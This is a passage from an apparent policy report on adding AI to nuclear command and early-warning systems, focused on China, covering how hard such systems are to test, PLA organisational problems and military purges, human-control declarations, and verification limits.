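Chinese writers describe the same problem. One, quoted by Su and Yuan, argues that "AI technology itself lacks certainty and explainability", while nuclear security depends on reliability and trust. The writer adds that people are unlikely to believe an instruction from a system that can't explain it. Even an accurate model might therefore be of little use in a crisis. Another author warns that an AI warning system's results are often hard to check in the real world. A third thinks engineers could build a more autonomous nuclear missile launcher, but lists reliability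 first among the obstacles, ahead of legal and moral objections and doubts about whether the military would trust it.

### Every update reopens the question

Retraining a neural network can change all of its learned numbers. A new version might recognise a reflection that fooled the old one but miss a dim missile that the old one would have caught. Engineers can check for this by running the new version on stored recordings, which takes far less time than collecting new ones. But if they repeatedly choose whichever version does best on the same recordings, they will gradually fit the model to those recordings, and its score will overstate how well it handles new signals. They therefore need a regular supply of recordings that they haven't used with any previous version.

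A team that recorded 100 independent signals a day would need eight years to collect 300,000 new ones. If it updated its model every three months, it would collect only about 9,000 between versions, enough to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 3,000.

If engineers stop updating the model instead, the data it receives will slowly diverge from the data it was trained on, a problem called model drift, because sensors deteriorate, companies launch new types of rocket, and rivals build new missiles. Engineers would have to choose between an old model with a long test record and a newer one that fits current conditions but has a shorter record. For nuclear warning, the old model is probably the better choice as long as someone is measuring its errors and they haven't started to increase.

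### When every part passes its test

An AI program can pass its own test and still cause a failure when engineers connect it to others. In the earlier example of four mistaken approvals, a satellite program prompted a radar to lower its threshold, and ordinary noise then looked like confirmation. Each program could have met its specification, because the fault was in the connection between them.

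The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of parts. Two hundred programmes can form 19,900 pairs. Most of these pairs never exchange data directly, but some may influence each other through a shared display or officer. Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture the full complexity of American nuclear command in a real crisis. He considers exercises and war games crucial but insufficient. He also warns of emergent behaviour, which nobody programmed and which appears only when several components interact.

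Participants in the 2026 roundtable described AI models as "spiky", because they can be very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. A high score on a general test is therefore weak evidence that a model will perform well at missile warning. The participants recommended testing the people and the software together.

The Vincennes shootdown shows why these systems are hard to test. Kahn and colleagues noted that the cruiser's computer had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, so it would have passed a test of the computer alone. Hays cites the case as a warning against leaving people too little time to think.

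The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* recommends tests with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. This is sensible, but it makes it even harder to run large numbers of trials. A computer can repeat a test thousands of times overnight, while a team of officers might manage a few realistic exercises in a week. The officers would also learn from each exercise, so the trials would not be independent.

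Even in the United States, where experts discuss these problems fairly openly, participants in the 2025 workshop knew of no process or set of measurements for judging proposals to add AI to NC3. China may have such a standard, but it has not published one.

### Making the problem smaller

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by giving AI a narrow task. The 2026 Federation of American Scientists report recommends starting with maintenance, logistics, searching for software flaws and sorting images. A maintenance program that wrongly predicts that a pump will fail wastes a spare part, and its developers soon learn of the mistake.

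But a narrow task can still carry risk. Hays rates automatic rerouting of messages as a medium risk, because the software might accidentally cut a key decision-maker out of the network. A successful tool can also be put to uses it was never tested for. For example, a program that counts aircraft in satellite images might later be used to help predict an attack. The report therefore recommends reviewing, testing and approving a tool again before it moves to a more sensitive role.

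Rule-based limits are another safeguard. A short, fixed program could reject any missile track that the radar had detected only after lowering its threshold. Engineers can read such a program and test all its branches. American early warning already uses rule-based software to combine data, according to the 2025 Federation of American Scientists report, which counts this as "classic AI". But a rule works only if its designers foresaw the problem, and a strict rule can block a real warning. For example, a program that ignored launches from outside known missile fields would prevent many false alarms but miss every missile fired from a submarine.

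A third approach is to run the AI beside the existing system without giving it any authority. Engineers compare the two systems' results and investigate every disagreement. This is probably the best way to measure false alarms, because the model receives real signals from the sensors it would use in service. If it processed 100 independent signals a day for a year without an error, engineers could rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 12,000. Officers on duty should not see the results during the trial, or the AI could influence their decisions before anyone has approved it. Unless an attack happens during the trial, this method cannot show how the model would perform in one.

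The last safeguard is manual fallback, in which officers take over if the AI fails. Hays argues that a nuclear command system should lose its functions gradually, so that one failed component does not disable the rest. Fallback works only if officers keep practising without the AI. Participants in the 2025 workshop worried that people who relied on machines would lose their skills and then panic when the machines failed.

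Switching to manual procedures would also use up some of the few minutes available in a submarine attack, and officers would first have to notice the failure. They would easily recognise a blank screen, but they might not notice that a model had begun to misjudge clouds, because the system may look the same as before.

Sometimes it is better not to use AI. The 2025 report recommends checking whether a simpler upgrade or a change in doctrine would achieve the same result at lower risk. China could, for example, use a second satellite to monitor the same missile field, or adopt a policy of waiting for a nuclear explosion before retaliating.

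### China's particular difficulties

No nuclear-armed state has recordings of an attack or can fully explain a large neural network, and the rule of three limits what any of them can prove by testing. China is also changing many parts of its nuclear forces at once. American engineers can install a new program in a warning network that has operated for decades and compare the results with a long record. China is adding satellites, silos and procedures for a faster response within a few years of one another. If an exercise produced a false warning, Chinese engineers might struggle to tell whether the fault lay in a sensor, the AI, a data link or the instructions officers followed.

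This also limits what China can learn by running AI beside an older system. China's oldest warning network detects only nuclear explosions, so it can't be used to check a missile warning. Chinese engineers could instead run rule-based software and a learned model on the same satellite data. If the two disagreed, the engineers would know that at least one was wrong, but a short record would make it harder to tell which.

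One advantage of building a new network is that China can design safeguards into it. Its engineers could give every sensor a separate link to the command post, use common clocks and formats, and keep learned models away from the equipment that sends launch orders. Adding these safeguards to a finished network would be slower and more expensive.

Kania thought that China might be more open than other countries to new technology in its NC3, partly to make up for military weaknesses. That openness could lead China to put AI into service before engineers had enough evidence that it worked. Su and Yuan, however, found general agreement among Chinese policy experts, academics and some PLA officers that AI should have only a supporting role in strategic command. Engineers would still have to test a supporting system as thoroughly as one with the authority to launch weapons, because leaders could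 act on its false alarms.

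## Why might the Chinese military struggle to use such systems well?

Even a warning model that passed every test would depend on people in the military to supply it with data, monitor its alarms and tell engineers when it is wrong. Chinese military writers complain that units keep data to themselves, that few officers understand AI and that testing standards are weak. These complaints concern the PLA as a whole, and outsiders do not know how far they apply to the Rocket Force.

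### The complaints in Chinese journals

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a CSET study, concentrates on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Most of the writers thought the United States was ahead in the field, and doubted that the PLA could gather enough data, protect its networks or test AI systems properly. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the articles, defence-industry engineers 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA 12. Bresnick chose the 59 from 130 articles he read after searching a Chinese journal database for those that mentioned AI or machine learning together with weapons, deterrence or strategic stability.

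Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discuss obstacles, so the study cannot show how common these doubts are. He also counted a recommendation to improve something as evidence of a weakness, since open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. This is reasonable, but it may make some problems look worse than they are. The articles' writers may also not have known about secret projects.

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the American research institute RAND, reviewed more than 100 journal articles and news items from January 2024 to July 2025. It drew on 16 journals in which PLA researchers publish, though the team could read only the abstracts of some articles. Most of the research was about speeding up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The Chinese writers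 still complained about scarce and poorly integrated data, and they worried that commanders did not understand AI well enough. The RAND team also looked for AI that sped up decisions or coordinated several machines, but found only conceptual discussions and no concrete applications.

The two studies differ most on escalation. Most of the writers Bresnick cites feared that new technology could encourage pre-emptive strikes and make escalation harder to control. Wang and colleagues found little on the subject and suggest that it may be a blind spot for the PLA. The difference is probably partly because Bresnick searched for "deterrence" and "strategic stability", while many of RAND's 16 journals are engineering titles such as *Tactical Missile Technology*. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that PLA researchers may also discuss escalation in classified journals or leave it to civilians. Still,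 it would be a problem if the engineers who build warning software never read work by the specialists who worry about nuclear war.

### Data that stays where it was collected

Bresnick cites experts from the Dalian Naval Academy who wrote that units record some military data on paper and seldom digitise it. Other writers said that the PLA keeps poor track of its data and does not make it visible enough to the rest of the military or to suppliers. They also said that information from radar, sonar and other sensors is hard to combine, and often impossible to send from a single platform to a processing centre in real time. According to one article, weapons development takes place in "scattered and chaotic conditions".

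Poor information sharing within the PLA could make a false alarm more convincing. Suppose a satellite reports a flash in the western Pacific, and the navy has good evidence that the nearest American missile submarine is 2,000 kilometres away. If that evidence doesn't reach the officers assessing the flash, they lose one of their best reasons to doubt it. The early-warning network may work better than the rest of the PLA, because China built much of it recently and for this one purpose. But even with a good warning network, officers would need the navy's help to judge a possible submarine launch.

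### The break-up of the Strategic Support Force

In April 2024 the PLA dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which it had created in 2015 to oversee space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare. It replaced the force with an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force. According to Wang and colleagues, Xi told the Information Support Force at its founding ceremony that it was a key pillar in planning, building and running the military's network information system. The PLA now has an organisation mainly responsible for the shared network, which could help with the data problem.

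The change also spread the work across more forces. Judging by the new forces' names and stated roles, the Aerospace Force probably runs the warning satellites, the Information Support Force carries much of their data, and the Cyberspace Force defends the network against intruders. The Rocket Force would act on the warnings. If a faulty data link produced a false alarm, engineers from all four might have to work out which force was responsible for the fault. The Strategic Support Force had ordered data-fusion and image-analysis software in 2020, and one of its successors would have had to take over whatever was still in use. No public evidence shows that the handover went badly.

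In June 2025 the PLA gave the Information Support Force its own engineering university, with ten majors that include big data and "intelligent vision". It did this by renaming an existing college of the National University of Defense Technology and raising its rank, so the change is better evidence of the PLA's priorities than of a large new supply of engineers.

### Engineers and users kept apart

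Engineers need to know when a model fails in use, but a military would be very reluctant to show a supplier recordings from a warning centre. Secrecy already limits conventional projects. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, notes that military AI needs data such as classified images and radar signatures, and that the PLA lacks many of these data sets.

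If the Rocket Force kept its false alarms secret from the company that wrote the software, the company could not fix the errors behind them. It might also train the next version on the same misleading substitute data as the last. China could reduce the problem by placing engineers with security clearances inside the warning centres. How it handles this is not public.

### Too few people who understand the software

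The PLA calls its officers' weaknesses the "five incapables". Wang and colleagues explain that these officers struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces and manage the unexpected. A warning officer's job consists largely of judging a situation and dealing with the unexpected.

PLA researchers have proposed standard courses in AI and a library of worked examples. One group suggests lending personnel to major national construction projects that use AI so they can gain experience with it. This would teach them to operate such tools, but not to recognize a false missile track.

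A shortage of trained officers would make it difficult to staff two separate teams, one that sees the software's answer and one that doesn't. Staffing one desk around the clock, or 168 hours a week, takes about five officers if each works 40 hours a week and has time for leave and training. A team with four desks would need about 20 officers, so two teams would need about 40 at each command post. That is a small number for a military of about two million people, but all 40 would have to understand both missile warning and the limits of AI.

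### Software that works on the day

The PLA's AI suppliers often have deadlines of only three to six months, which likely gives them a strong reason to build something that performs well in a demonstration. The deadlines alone don't show what they delivered. The writers Bresnick studied complained that trials were expensive and that the PLA lacked standards for testing intelligent weapons. Without such standards, an officer would find it hard to justify rejecting a product that had done well in a demonstration.

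Official publicity also makes it hard to tell how much the PLA has achieved. Before the September 2025 military parade, *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, praised the "high levels of informatization and intelligence" of the equipment on show. According to Wang and colleagues, one of the article's three examples was uncrewed combat systems, but the other two were simulations used to rehearse the parade and AI used to register and monitor equipment.

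A demonstration is a particularly poor test of a warning system. A supplier could show the software recognising ten simulated attacks out of ten, and the buyers would learn almost nothing about how often it raises a false alarm. Even if the software made no errors in six months of testing on 100 independent signals a day, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 6,000.

### Control from Beijing

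Some PLA researchers favour mission command, in which a commander sets the aim and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future* (2026) finds that mission command conflicts with Beijing's preference for centralised political control. Bresnick thinks centralised decision-making may also limit the PLA's use of decision-support systems (*China bets big on military AI*, Center for European Policy Analysis).

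Central control is a valuable safeguard for nuclear weapons because it keeps missile brigades from acting on their own initiative. RAND warns that mission command, which gives subordinates more freedom to decide, could lead to more aggressive and uncoordinated behaviour in a crisis. However, central control could be harmful when software fails. If an officer notices that a model has begun to mistake clouds for missiles and must ask Beijing before disconnecting it, the leaders may receive several false alarms while he waits. The Rocket Force could let officers switch off the software without giving them any authority over a launch, but it would have to write that rule in advance.

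### Exercises that hide mistakes

China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it relies heavily on exercises to find out what works. Some writers in Bresnick's study warned that exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, and that an AI system trained on them may behave differently in war.

The PLA does sometimes let its units fail. In a series of exercises in 2014 at Zhurihe, a training base in Inner Mongolia, six of the seven visiting units lost to the brigade that plays the enemy. But those were army exercises, and no comparable results for missile warning are public. Published accounts of the November 2021 exercise, in which a battalion fired before an incoming missile could hit it, do not mention any option to question the warning.

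To give officers practice at stopping false alarms, exercise organisers would sometimes have to send crews a false alarm without telling them it was false, using equipment that could not launch anything. They would also have to praise a commander who refused to pass it on, even though the same refusal could delay a counterattack if the alarm were real.

### The purges

Xi has removed so many senior officers that the commission in charge of China's nuclear weapons is almost empty. The Rio Times' *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026) covers the main cases. The table shows what happened to the seven people who sat on the commission in 2022.

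| Member in 2022 | Main post | Position in early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | In office |
| Zhang Youxia | Vice-chairman | Under investigation from January 2026, expelled from the party in September |
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | Expelled in October 2025 |
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister | Last seen in public in August 2023, expelled in June 2024 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Under investigation from January 2026, expelled in September |
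| Miao Hua | Head of the Political Work Department | Expelled in October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of the discipline body | Vice-chairman since October 2025 |

The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) reported that the official charges against Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli included disloyalty, corruption and dereliction of duty. In late October 2026, the party's Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 33 senior officials, of whom 16 were from the military, according to El País's *Xi Jinping refuerza la disciplina en el Partido Comunista de China*. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank cited by The Rio Times, had already counted more than 100 senior officers removed between 2022 and February 2026.

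In July 2023 Xi replaced the Rocket Force's commander and political commissar at the same time, giving the posts to officers from the navy and the air force. The new commander, Wang Houbin, was among the nine senior officers whose expulsion the defence ministry announced in October 2025.

The purge has also reached the defence industry. The Tribune's *CCP expels 33 Central Committee members as Xi Jinping's purge deepens* lists former heads of the China National Nuclear Corporation and of the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, which makes missiles and has worked on deep learning for radar. It also lists a senior official of the office that coordinates military and civilian development. The article relies on The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Communist Party, so these details need confirmation.

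These removals leave Xi with very few military colleagues to consult about a nuclear warning. The only other member of the commission, Zhang Shengmin, ran the military's anti-corruption body until July 2026, according to El País. If a launch requires the consent of the commission's leaders, as Cunningham concluded, those leaders are now Xi and Zhang, whose career depends on Xi. Kania thought it likely that Xi could always decide alone. In that case, the purge has changed the advice he receives more than it has changed the formal rule for authorizing a launch.

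### What the purges may have done to readiness and honesty

Claims about the effect on readiness are much less certain. In January 2024, Bloomberg reported that US intelligence had found Chinese missiles filled with water instead of fuel and silo lids that did not work properly. It cited unnamed people familiar with the assessments, and nobody has published the evidence. The claim about water could apply only to liquid-fuelled missiles, but the missiles that the Pentagon believes China has put in its new silos use solid fuel.

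Other evidence suggests that the force kept working. The PLA rapidly tested several ICBMs in December 2024, about 17 months after the Rocket Force lost its commander. The investigations could even have improved readiness if they led to repairs. But a successful test cannot show how the command system would perform in a crisis with most of its senior posts vacant or newly filled.

The effect on candid reporting is also a guess, though there are good reasons to worry. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear may not want to admit that an expensive system has failed, especially if the person who bought it is still powerful. Or they may report every fault so that nobody can accuse them of hiding one. No public study has measured which response is more common.

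Hidden errors would make a warning system seem more reliable than it was. In the earlier single-sensor example, about 9 per cent of alarms were real. If crews reported only a quarter of the false alarms, engineers would tell the leaders that an alarm had a 28 per cent chance of being real, about three times the true figure, and the leaders would trust alarms too much. Automatic logs that engineers could read directly would help, as long as nobody could edit them.

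### The case that China's approach is working

Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul argued in March 2026 that the PLA was "delivering" on its plans for AI. They say China is trying out existing technology rather than waiting for a breakthrough, and expects small improvements to add up. They think the PLA would learn quickly even if some systems failed, so short deadlines are a strength for drones or cyber defence, even though they look like a weakness in nuclear warning.

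Bresnick's later article does not fully reverse the view in his 2024 study. The study used journal articles from 2020 to 2022, while the later article draws on procurement requests, which are better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what it can do. He and his colleagues still describe the officer corps as weak and inexperienced, and say that China's leaders do not trust the chain of command. They fear that the PLA will use AI to make up for its officers' weaknesses and rely on it too heavily.

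China also has a wide choice of suppliers. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, the government encourages civilian firms and universities to work for the military. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 AI-related contract award notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned conglomerates still received most of the money, according to Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US*, but younger firms won many of the contracts, especially for software, subsystems and data services. Private companies can also build whole weapons, such as Tengden's TB-001, a large drone similar to the American Reaper (Defense One, 2025).

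Daily Excelsior's *China's deepening civilian, military AI ties pose challenge to US* quotes McFaul and colleagues' conclusion that China had "to some degree" created competition in an inefficient industry. This weakens the idea that the PLA cannot obtain good software. A small company that sells image recognition to the navy could improve the methods that state firms later use in warning satellites.

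A wider choice of suppliers will probably help nuclear forces less, and more slowly. Nuclear command software is likely to remain with the state conglomerates, whose staff already have security clearances, and no supplier can provide recordings of a real attack. Having more suppliers also doesn't make officers more willing to question the software, or the commission more willing to hear about its faults.

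Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concludes that outsiders cannot accurately judge how much AI the PLA has built into its current forces. Optimists and pessimists about the PLA's progress may both be right about different parts of the military, since it could be good at buying drones but poor at running a warning centre.

### Is slow adoption safer?

Slow adoption would lower the nuclear risk by delaying any false alarms an AI model might raise. Officers would keep practising without the model, and engineers would have time to collect recordings. China could also use the delay to copy what works elsewhere. But it would have to wait longer for any improvements, such as software that detects conflicting readings from two sensors.

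Official deadlines may discourage lengthy testing. Xi has set the PLA a goal for 2027, the hundredth anniversary of its founding, though China has published few details. Yuan describes 2035 as another important milestone, and the government wants "world-class" armed forces by the middle of the century. None of these goals requires AI in nuclear command, but officers who want to show progress may prefer a system they can announce to one that needs several more years of testing.

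The two nearer dates leave very different amounts of time for testing. Suppose engineers began a trial in January 2027 with 100 independent signals a day. If the model made no errors in the first year, they still could not rule out a true rate of about three errors a year. To rule out an error rate of 1 in 100,000 signals, they would have to continue without an error until early 2035. The 2035 target therefore leaves enough time to test carefully for false alarms, but only if the engineers start soon and don't have to begin again after an update.

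No public evidence shows that a deadline has brought a poorly tested AI system into China's nuclear forces. The short deadlines in the procurement records apply to prototypes for other purposes. A reckless rush is also less likely because China's leaders have traditionally accepted a less ready nuclear force in return for tighter control.

The greater danger is that China's missiles will be ready before the organisation that operates them. China can build silos and satellites on schedule even if officers are still learning to question a model and units are still hiding the model's errors. If China adopted launch on warning at that point, slow progress with AI would offer little protection, because its leaders would already have committed to deciding within minutes and might accept untested software to save time.

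## Can anyone verify that humans remain in control?

If China put untested software into its nuclear command posts to save time, other governments would probably not find out. Xi has affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but only in a single sentence that defines none of its terms. No government has a proven way to check from outside whether a state is keeping such a promise. Governments can still reduce some of the danger without inspecting each other's computers.

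### What China has promised

China has made three main statements on human control of military AI. In a position paper for the United Nations in December 2021, it wrote that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. In November 2024, six months after their governments held talks on AI, Xi and President Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's November 2025 white paper on arms control returned to the broader wording, calling for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control without singling out nuclear ones.

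Saalman takes the change as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could shift. It may mean less than that, because the passage in the white paper is about military AI in general, and "all relevant weapons systems" could include nuclear weapons. But China has not said which systems are relevant.

The table compares these statements with a joint paper that France, Britain and the United States submitted to a nuclear treaty conference in 2022, and with a resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2025.

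| Statement | What humans should control | Does it cover AI that detects an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2021 | "Relevant weapon systems" | Probably not, since a warning satellite is not a weapon |
| France, Britain and the United States, 2022 | Actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes, if detection counts as critical |
| China and the United States, 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
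| China, 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" | Probably not |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | "Command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons" | Yes |

### What the 2024 affirmation permits

Either government could keep its word, read literally, and still let AI do any of the following:

- choose which heat signals to report as missile launches
- combine satellite and radar data and estimate how many missiles are coming
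- predict from news and troop movements that an attack is likely
- raise the alert level or send mobile launchers out of their garages
- write the leaders' briefing and recommend a nuclear strike
- select targets for a strike that the leaders have approved
- transmit the launch order and steer the missile.

The affirmation does not clearly rule out automatic retaliation. Leaders could decide in peacetime that a computer should fire if Beijing were destroyed, and later claim that humans had made the decision, though most people would call this an evasion. A stricter promise would require a person to approve each launch after seeing the evidence for it.

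Other common phrases are just as vague. A machine with a human "in the loop" usually has to wait for a person's approval, while one with a human "on the loop" acts unless a person stops it. If an officer had five minutes to respond to a warning and froze, the first arrangement would prevent a launch and the second would allow one. SIPRI notes that governments may mean either arrangement when they say "human control".

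Talks on conventional autonomous weapons have produced a more demanding standard. According to SIPRI, a 2024 UN report on these talks says people need enough information about a weapon's capabilities and the situation it is used in. They should also be able to exercise judgement, limit the weapon's targets and area of operation, change its mission and switch it off. By this standard, missile-warning officers would need to know how often their software was wrong, and be able to see the original signals and disconnect the software. The assessment officer in the earlier example of four mistaken approvals could not open the original signals, so she would not have had control by this standard.

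Governments disagree about whether to apply this standard of human control to nuclear forces. Some officials from countries without nuclear weapons object to the principle because they fear that insisting on it could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. The United States left a sentence on the subject out of its 2023 declaration on military AI while seeking other countries' support for the declaration.

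### The votes and the summits

The UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), its resolution on AI in nuclear command, on 1 December 2025, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* calls it the Assembly's first attempt to address these risks. The resolution, which does not bind governments, demands human control and oversight of NC3 and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems will not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves.

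China abstained, as did India and Pakistan. The other six nuclear-armed states, including the United States and Russia, voted against, according to a commentary by RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

These votes do not show that any of the nine nuclear-armed states wants a machine to launch its weapons. France and Britain opposed the resolution even though it notes their own policy of human control, and China abstained even though it cites China's 2024 affirmation of human control. They may have objected to the resolution's scope, since it covers the whole command system and calls for published policies.

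The UN General Assembly adopted a more general resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. The UN does not list China among the countries that opposed it or abstained.

China has also not endorsed some declarations from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. In September 2024, 63 countries endorsed a document that called for human control in nuclear decisions, but China did not. Xi affirmed much the same principle with Biden two months later, so China was probably objecting to the forum or to other parts of the text. In February 2026, both China and the United States declined to join the next declaration, according to a Reuters report cited by Yuan. Saalman writes that China also did not endorse the call to action from the first summit, in 2023, but Reuters reported at the time that China had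 signed it.

Talks between the United States and China made some progress in 2026. Axios reported that after Trump and Xi met in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement, reported by The Express Tribune, called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel would help with a nuclear false alarm only if both governments agreed that it counted as an AI incident.

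The two countries were much further apart at the UN Security Council that month. The American representative rejected global governance of AI, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation, according to the Russian news site CNews (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "some major powers" of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony".

Wider nuclear diplomacy has stalled. The review conference of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty ended without consensus in May 2026. In October, 150 countries voted for a Japanese-led resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons, and China was one of seven that voted against it (Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026)). In November, a UN committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI that explicitly excludes military uses. Then, at a review conference of the treaty banning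 nuclear weapons, 75 states called on nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under full human control. All nine nuclear-armed states, including China, boycotted the meeting, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat (2026).

### Why Beijing says so little

According to Yuan, analysts think Beijing wants to keep as much flexibility as possible in military AI while it competes with the United States. He calls China's position ambivalent because Beijing proposes rules for military AI but avoids declarations that would limit its own choices.

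Secrecy also helps protect China's nuclear force. The United States has several times as many warheads and is better at finding an opponent's missiles. If China revealed which command posts used AI, what data the software received and when people could override it, American planners would learn where to aim a cyberattack. The United States would face the same risk from similar disclosures, but losing part of its larger force would weaken it less. This explanation is an inference, as Chinese officials have not publicly given it as their reason for avoiding commitments on AI.

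China and the United States also have little experience of nuclear talks with each other. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened the United States and the Soviet Union into serious discussions, but Yuan sees no comparable turning point between the United States and China. The two countries developed a few military confidence-building measures between 1998 and 2015, but their nuclear talks were mostly unofficial meetings between experts.

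China has called for agreements that would prohibit countries from using AI-enabled weapons to attack each other's strategic assets. Such agreements would address Chinese leaders' fear that AI could help the United States destroy their missiles. They would also suit China because the United States would probably give up more military options than China would, and no foreign inspector would need to enter a Chinese command post.

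### Washington's own ambiguities

The United States has published far more about its nuclear command than China has, but its promises also leave gaps. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Software on American warning satellites has long filtered out most infrared readings before any officer sees them. Either this filtering is critical to informing the president and has no human in the loop, or it isn't critical and the promise covers less than it seems to.

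For conventional weapons, the Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead of human control. American officials argue that nobody can supervise a weapon continuously from launch to impact. But having a different rule for nuclear weapons creates a problem for aircraft and other systems that can carry either kind, because it is unclear which rule applies before they are armed.

American policy may also be changing. The Trump administration published no new posture review in 2025, and its AI plan that year puts competitiveness ahead of regulation, according to Saalman. Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether the 2022 promise still holds. In 2023, members of Congress introduced a bill to ban spending federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system. A law would be firmer than a posture review, since a president couldn't repeal it alone and Congress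 could investigate whether the Pentagon was obeying it.

### Counting missiles and inspecting software

Arms-control inspectors can count missiles because missiles are large, expensive and slow to build. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, each missile had its own identification number, and each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, which were covered to hide their design. The treaty expired in February 2026, and China was never a party to it.

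Random checks work well under such a system. Suppose a country declares 100 missiles and secretly puts extra warheads on five of them. Inspectors who check 30 missiles at random have an 84 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. Even a small risk of exposure might deter a country from cheating, because moving or altering a missile takes time and satellites may detect the work.

Counting from satellite images has limits, so analysts disagree about how many of China's new silos contain missiles. Inspectors could settle that question by opening a few silos chosen at random.

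Inspectors have nothing comparable to count in software. A compact image-recognition model with 10 million learned numbers, stored at four bytes each, takes up 40 megabytes and fits on a memory card. Engineers could delete it before an inspection and restore it afterward. Inspectors could check every computer they were shown and still miss one in another building.

Cryptography could solve a small part of this problem. A "hash" is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character in the file produces a different hash. Inspectors could record the hash of an approved program and check it again a year later. A match would show that the file was the same, but not that the command post was using it. Each legitimate update would change the hash, so inspectors would have to examine the new version from scratch.

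Inspectors could not tell from the program alone whether humans remain in control, because the same model could advise an officer or trigger an alert automatically, depending on how engineers had connected it to other equipment. To find out which, they would have to trace the connections from the sensors to the launch crews. In doing so, they would learn which cables carried the orders, where the backup links ran and which computers could block a message. No government would willingly give a rival this information, because it would show how to disable the country's nuclear forces.

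Inspectors could more easily confirm that officers were present than that they used independent judgement. An inspector might watch an officer press "confirm" without knowing whether she had examined the signal or accepted the software's answer out of automation bias.

A test with false alarms would be more informative. If a crew rejected all ten false alarms in a test, observers could be 95 per cent confident only that it would accept fewer than about 26 per cent of similar ones. The rate in daily work could be higher, because officers who know that foreigners are watching will probably check more carefully.

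Storing warheads away from missiles stops any program from starting a nuclear war by itself, and a promise to keep doing so would be easier to check than a promise about software. Inspectors could measure radiation at a silo to see whether the missile there carried a warhead, and satellites might detect convoys leaving the warhead depots. China would be reluctant to allow such checks because they would reveal how ready its forces were. The arrangement also would not work for submarines that carry armed missiles on patrol.

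### What governments can do without inspections

Negotiators could begin by agreeing on what "NC3" means. SIPRI reports that in China the term refers mainly to command-and-control software, whereas the American term also includes the infrastructure for monitoring threats, planning, and directing forces. The two sides could therefore agree to "keep AI out of NC3" without realizing that only one of them thinks this covers warning satellites. Experts from China, the United States, Russia, Britain and France have discussed AI and nuclear command at informal meetings. According to Yuan, they suggested a general declaration on keeping a human in the loop and regular talks on reducing nuclear risk.

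Governments could then make a separate declaration for each function. SIPRI recommends that states make national declarations on AI in nuclear forces and clarify how human oversight would apply to different functions. The table illustrates what such declarations might contain.

| Function | Possible declaration |
|---|---|
| Detecting an attack | Officers can see sensor data that AI has not filtered |
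| Assessing the warning | A second team judges the evidence without seeing the AI's answer |
| Advising leaders | Briefings state which parts AI wrote or influenced |
| Ordering a launch | No program can create or approve an order |
| Delivering a weapon | No nuclear-armed vehicle chooses its own target |

None of these declarations would reveal where a computer is or how it works. India published an outline of its nuclear command structure in 2003, which shows that even a secretive nuclear-armed state can disclose some of its procedures.

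A government could lie about keeping humans in control, and outsiders might never know, but a public declaration could still influence its own military. An officer told to connect a model to the launch network could cite the published rule and refuse. This would probably work less well in China, especially after the purges, than in a country with independent courts and newspapers, but a rule that Xi had personally endorsed would have authority.

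Incident notification would help after something had gone wrong. Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963 and agreed in 2013 to add a link for cyber incidents. SIPRI suggests similar hotlines for military AI. China could use one to explain that a software error had caused it to disperse its launchers, or the United States could report that it had lost control of a drone near the Chinese coast. In September 2024, China gave the United States advance notice of an ICBM test over the Pacific, which shows that it will sometimes share such information.

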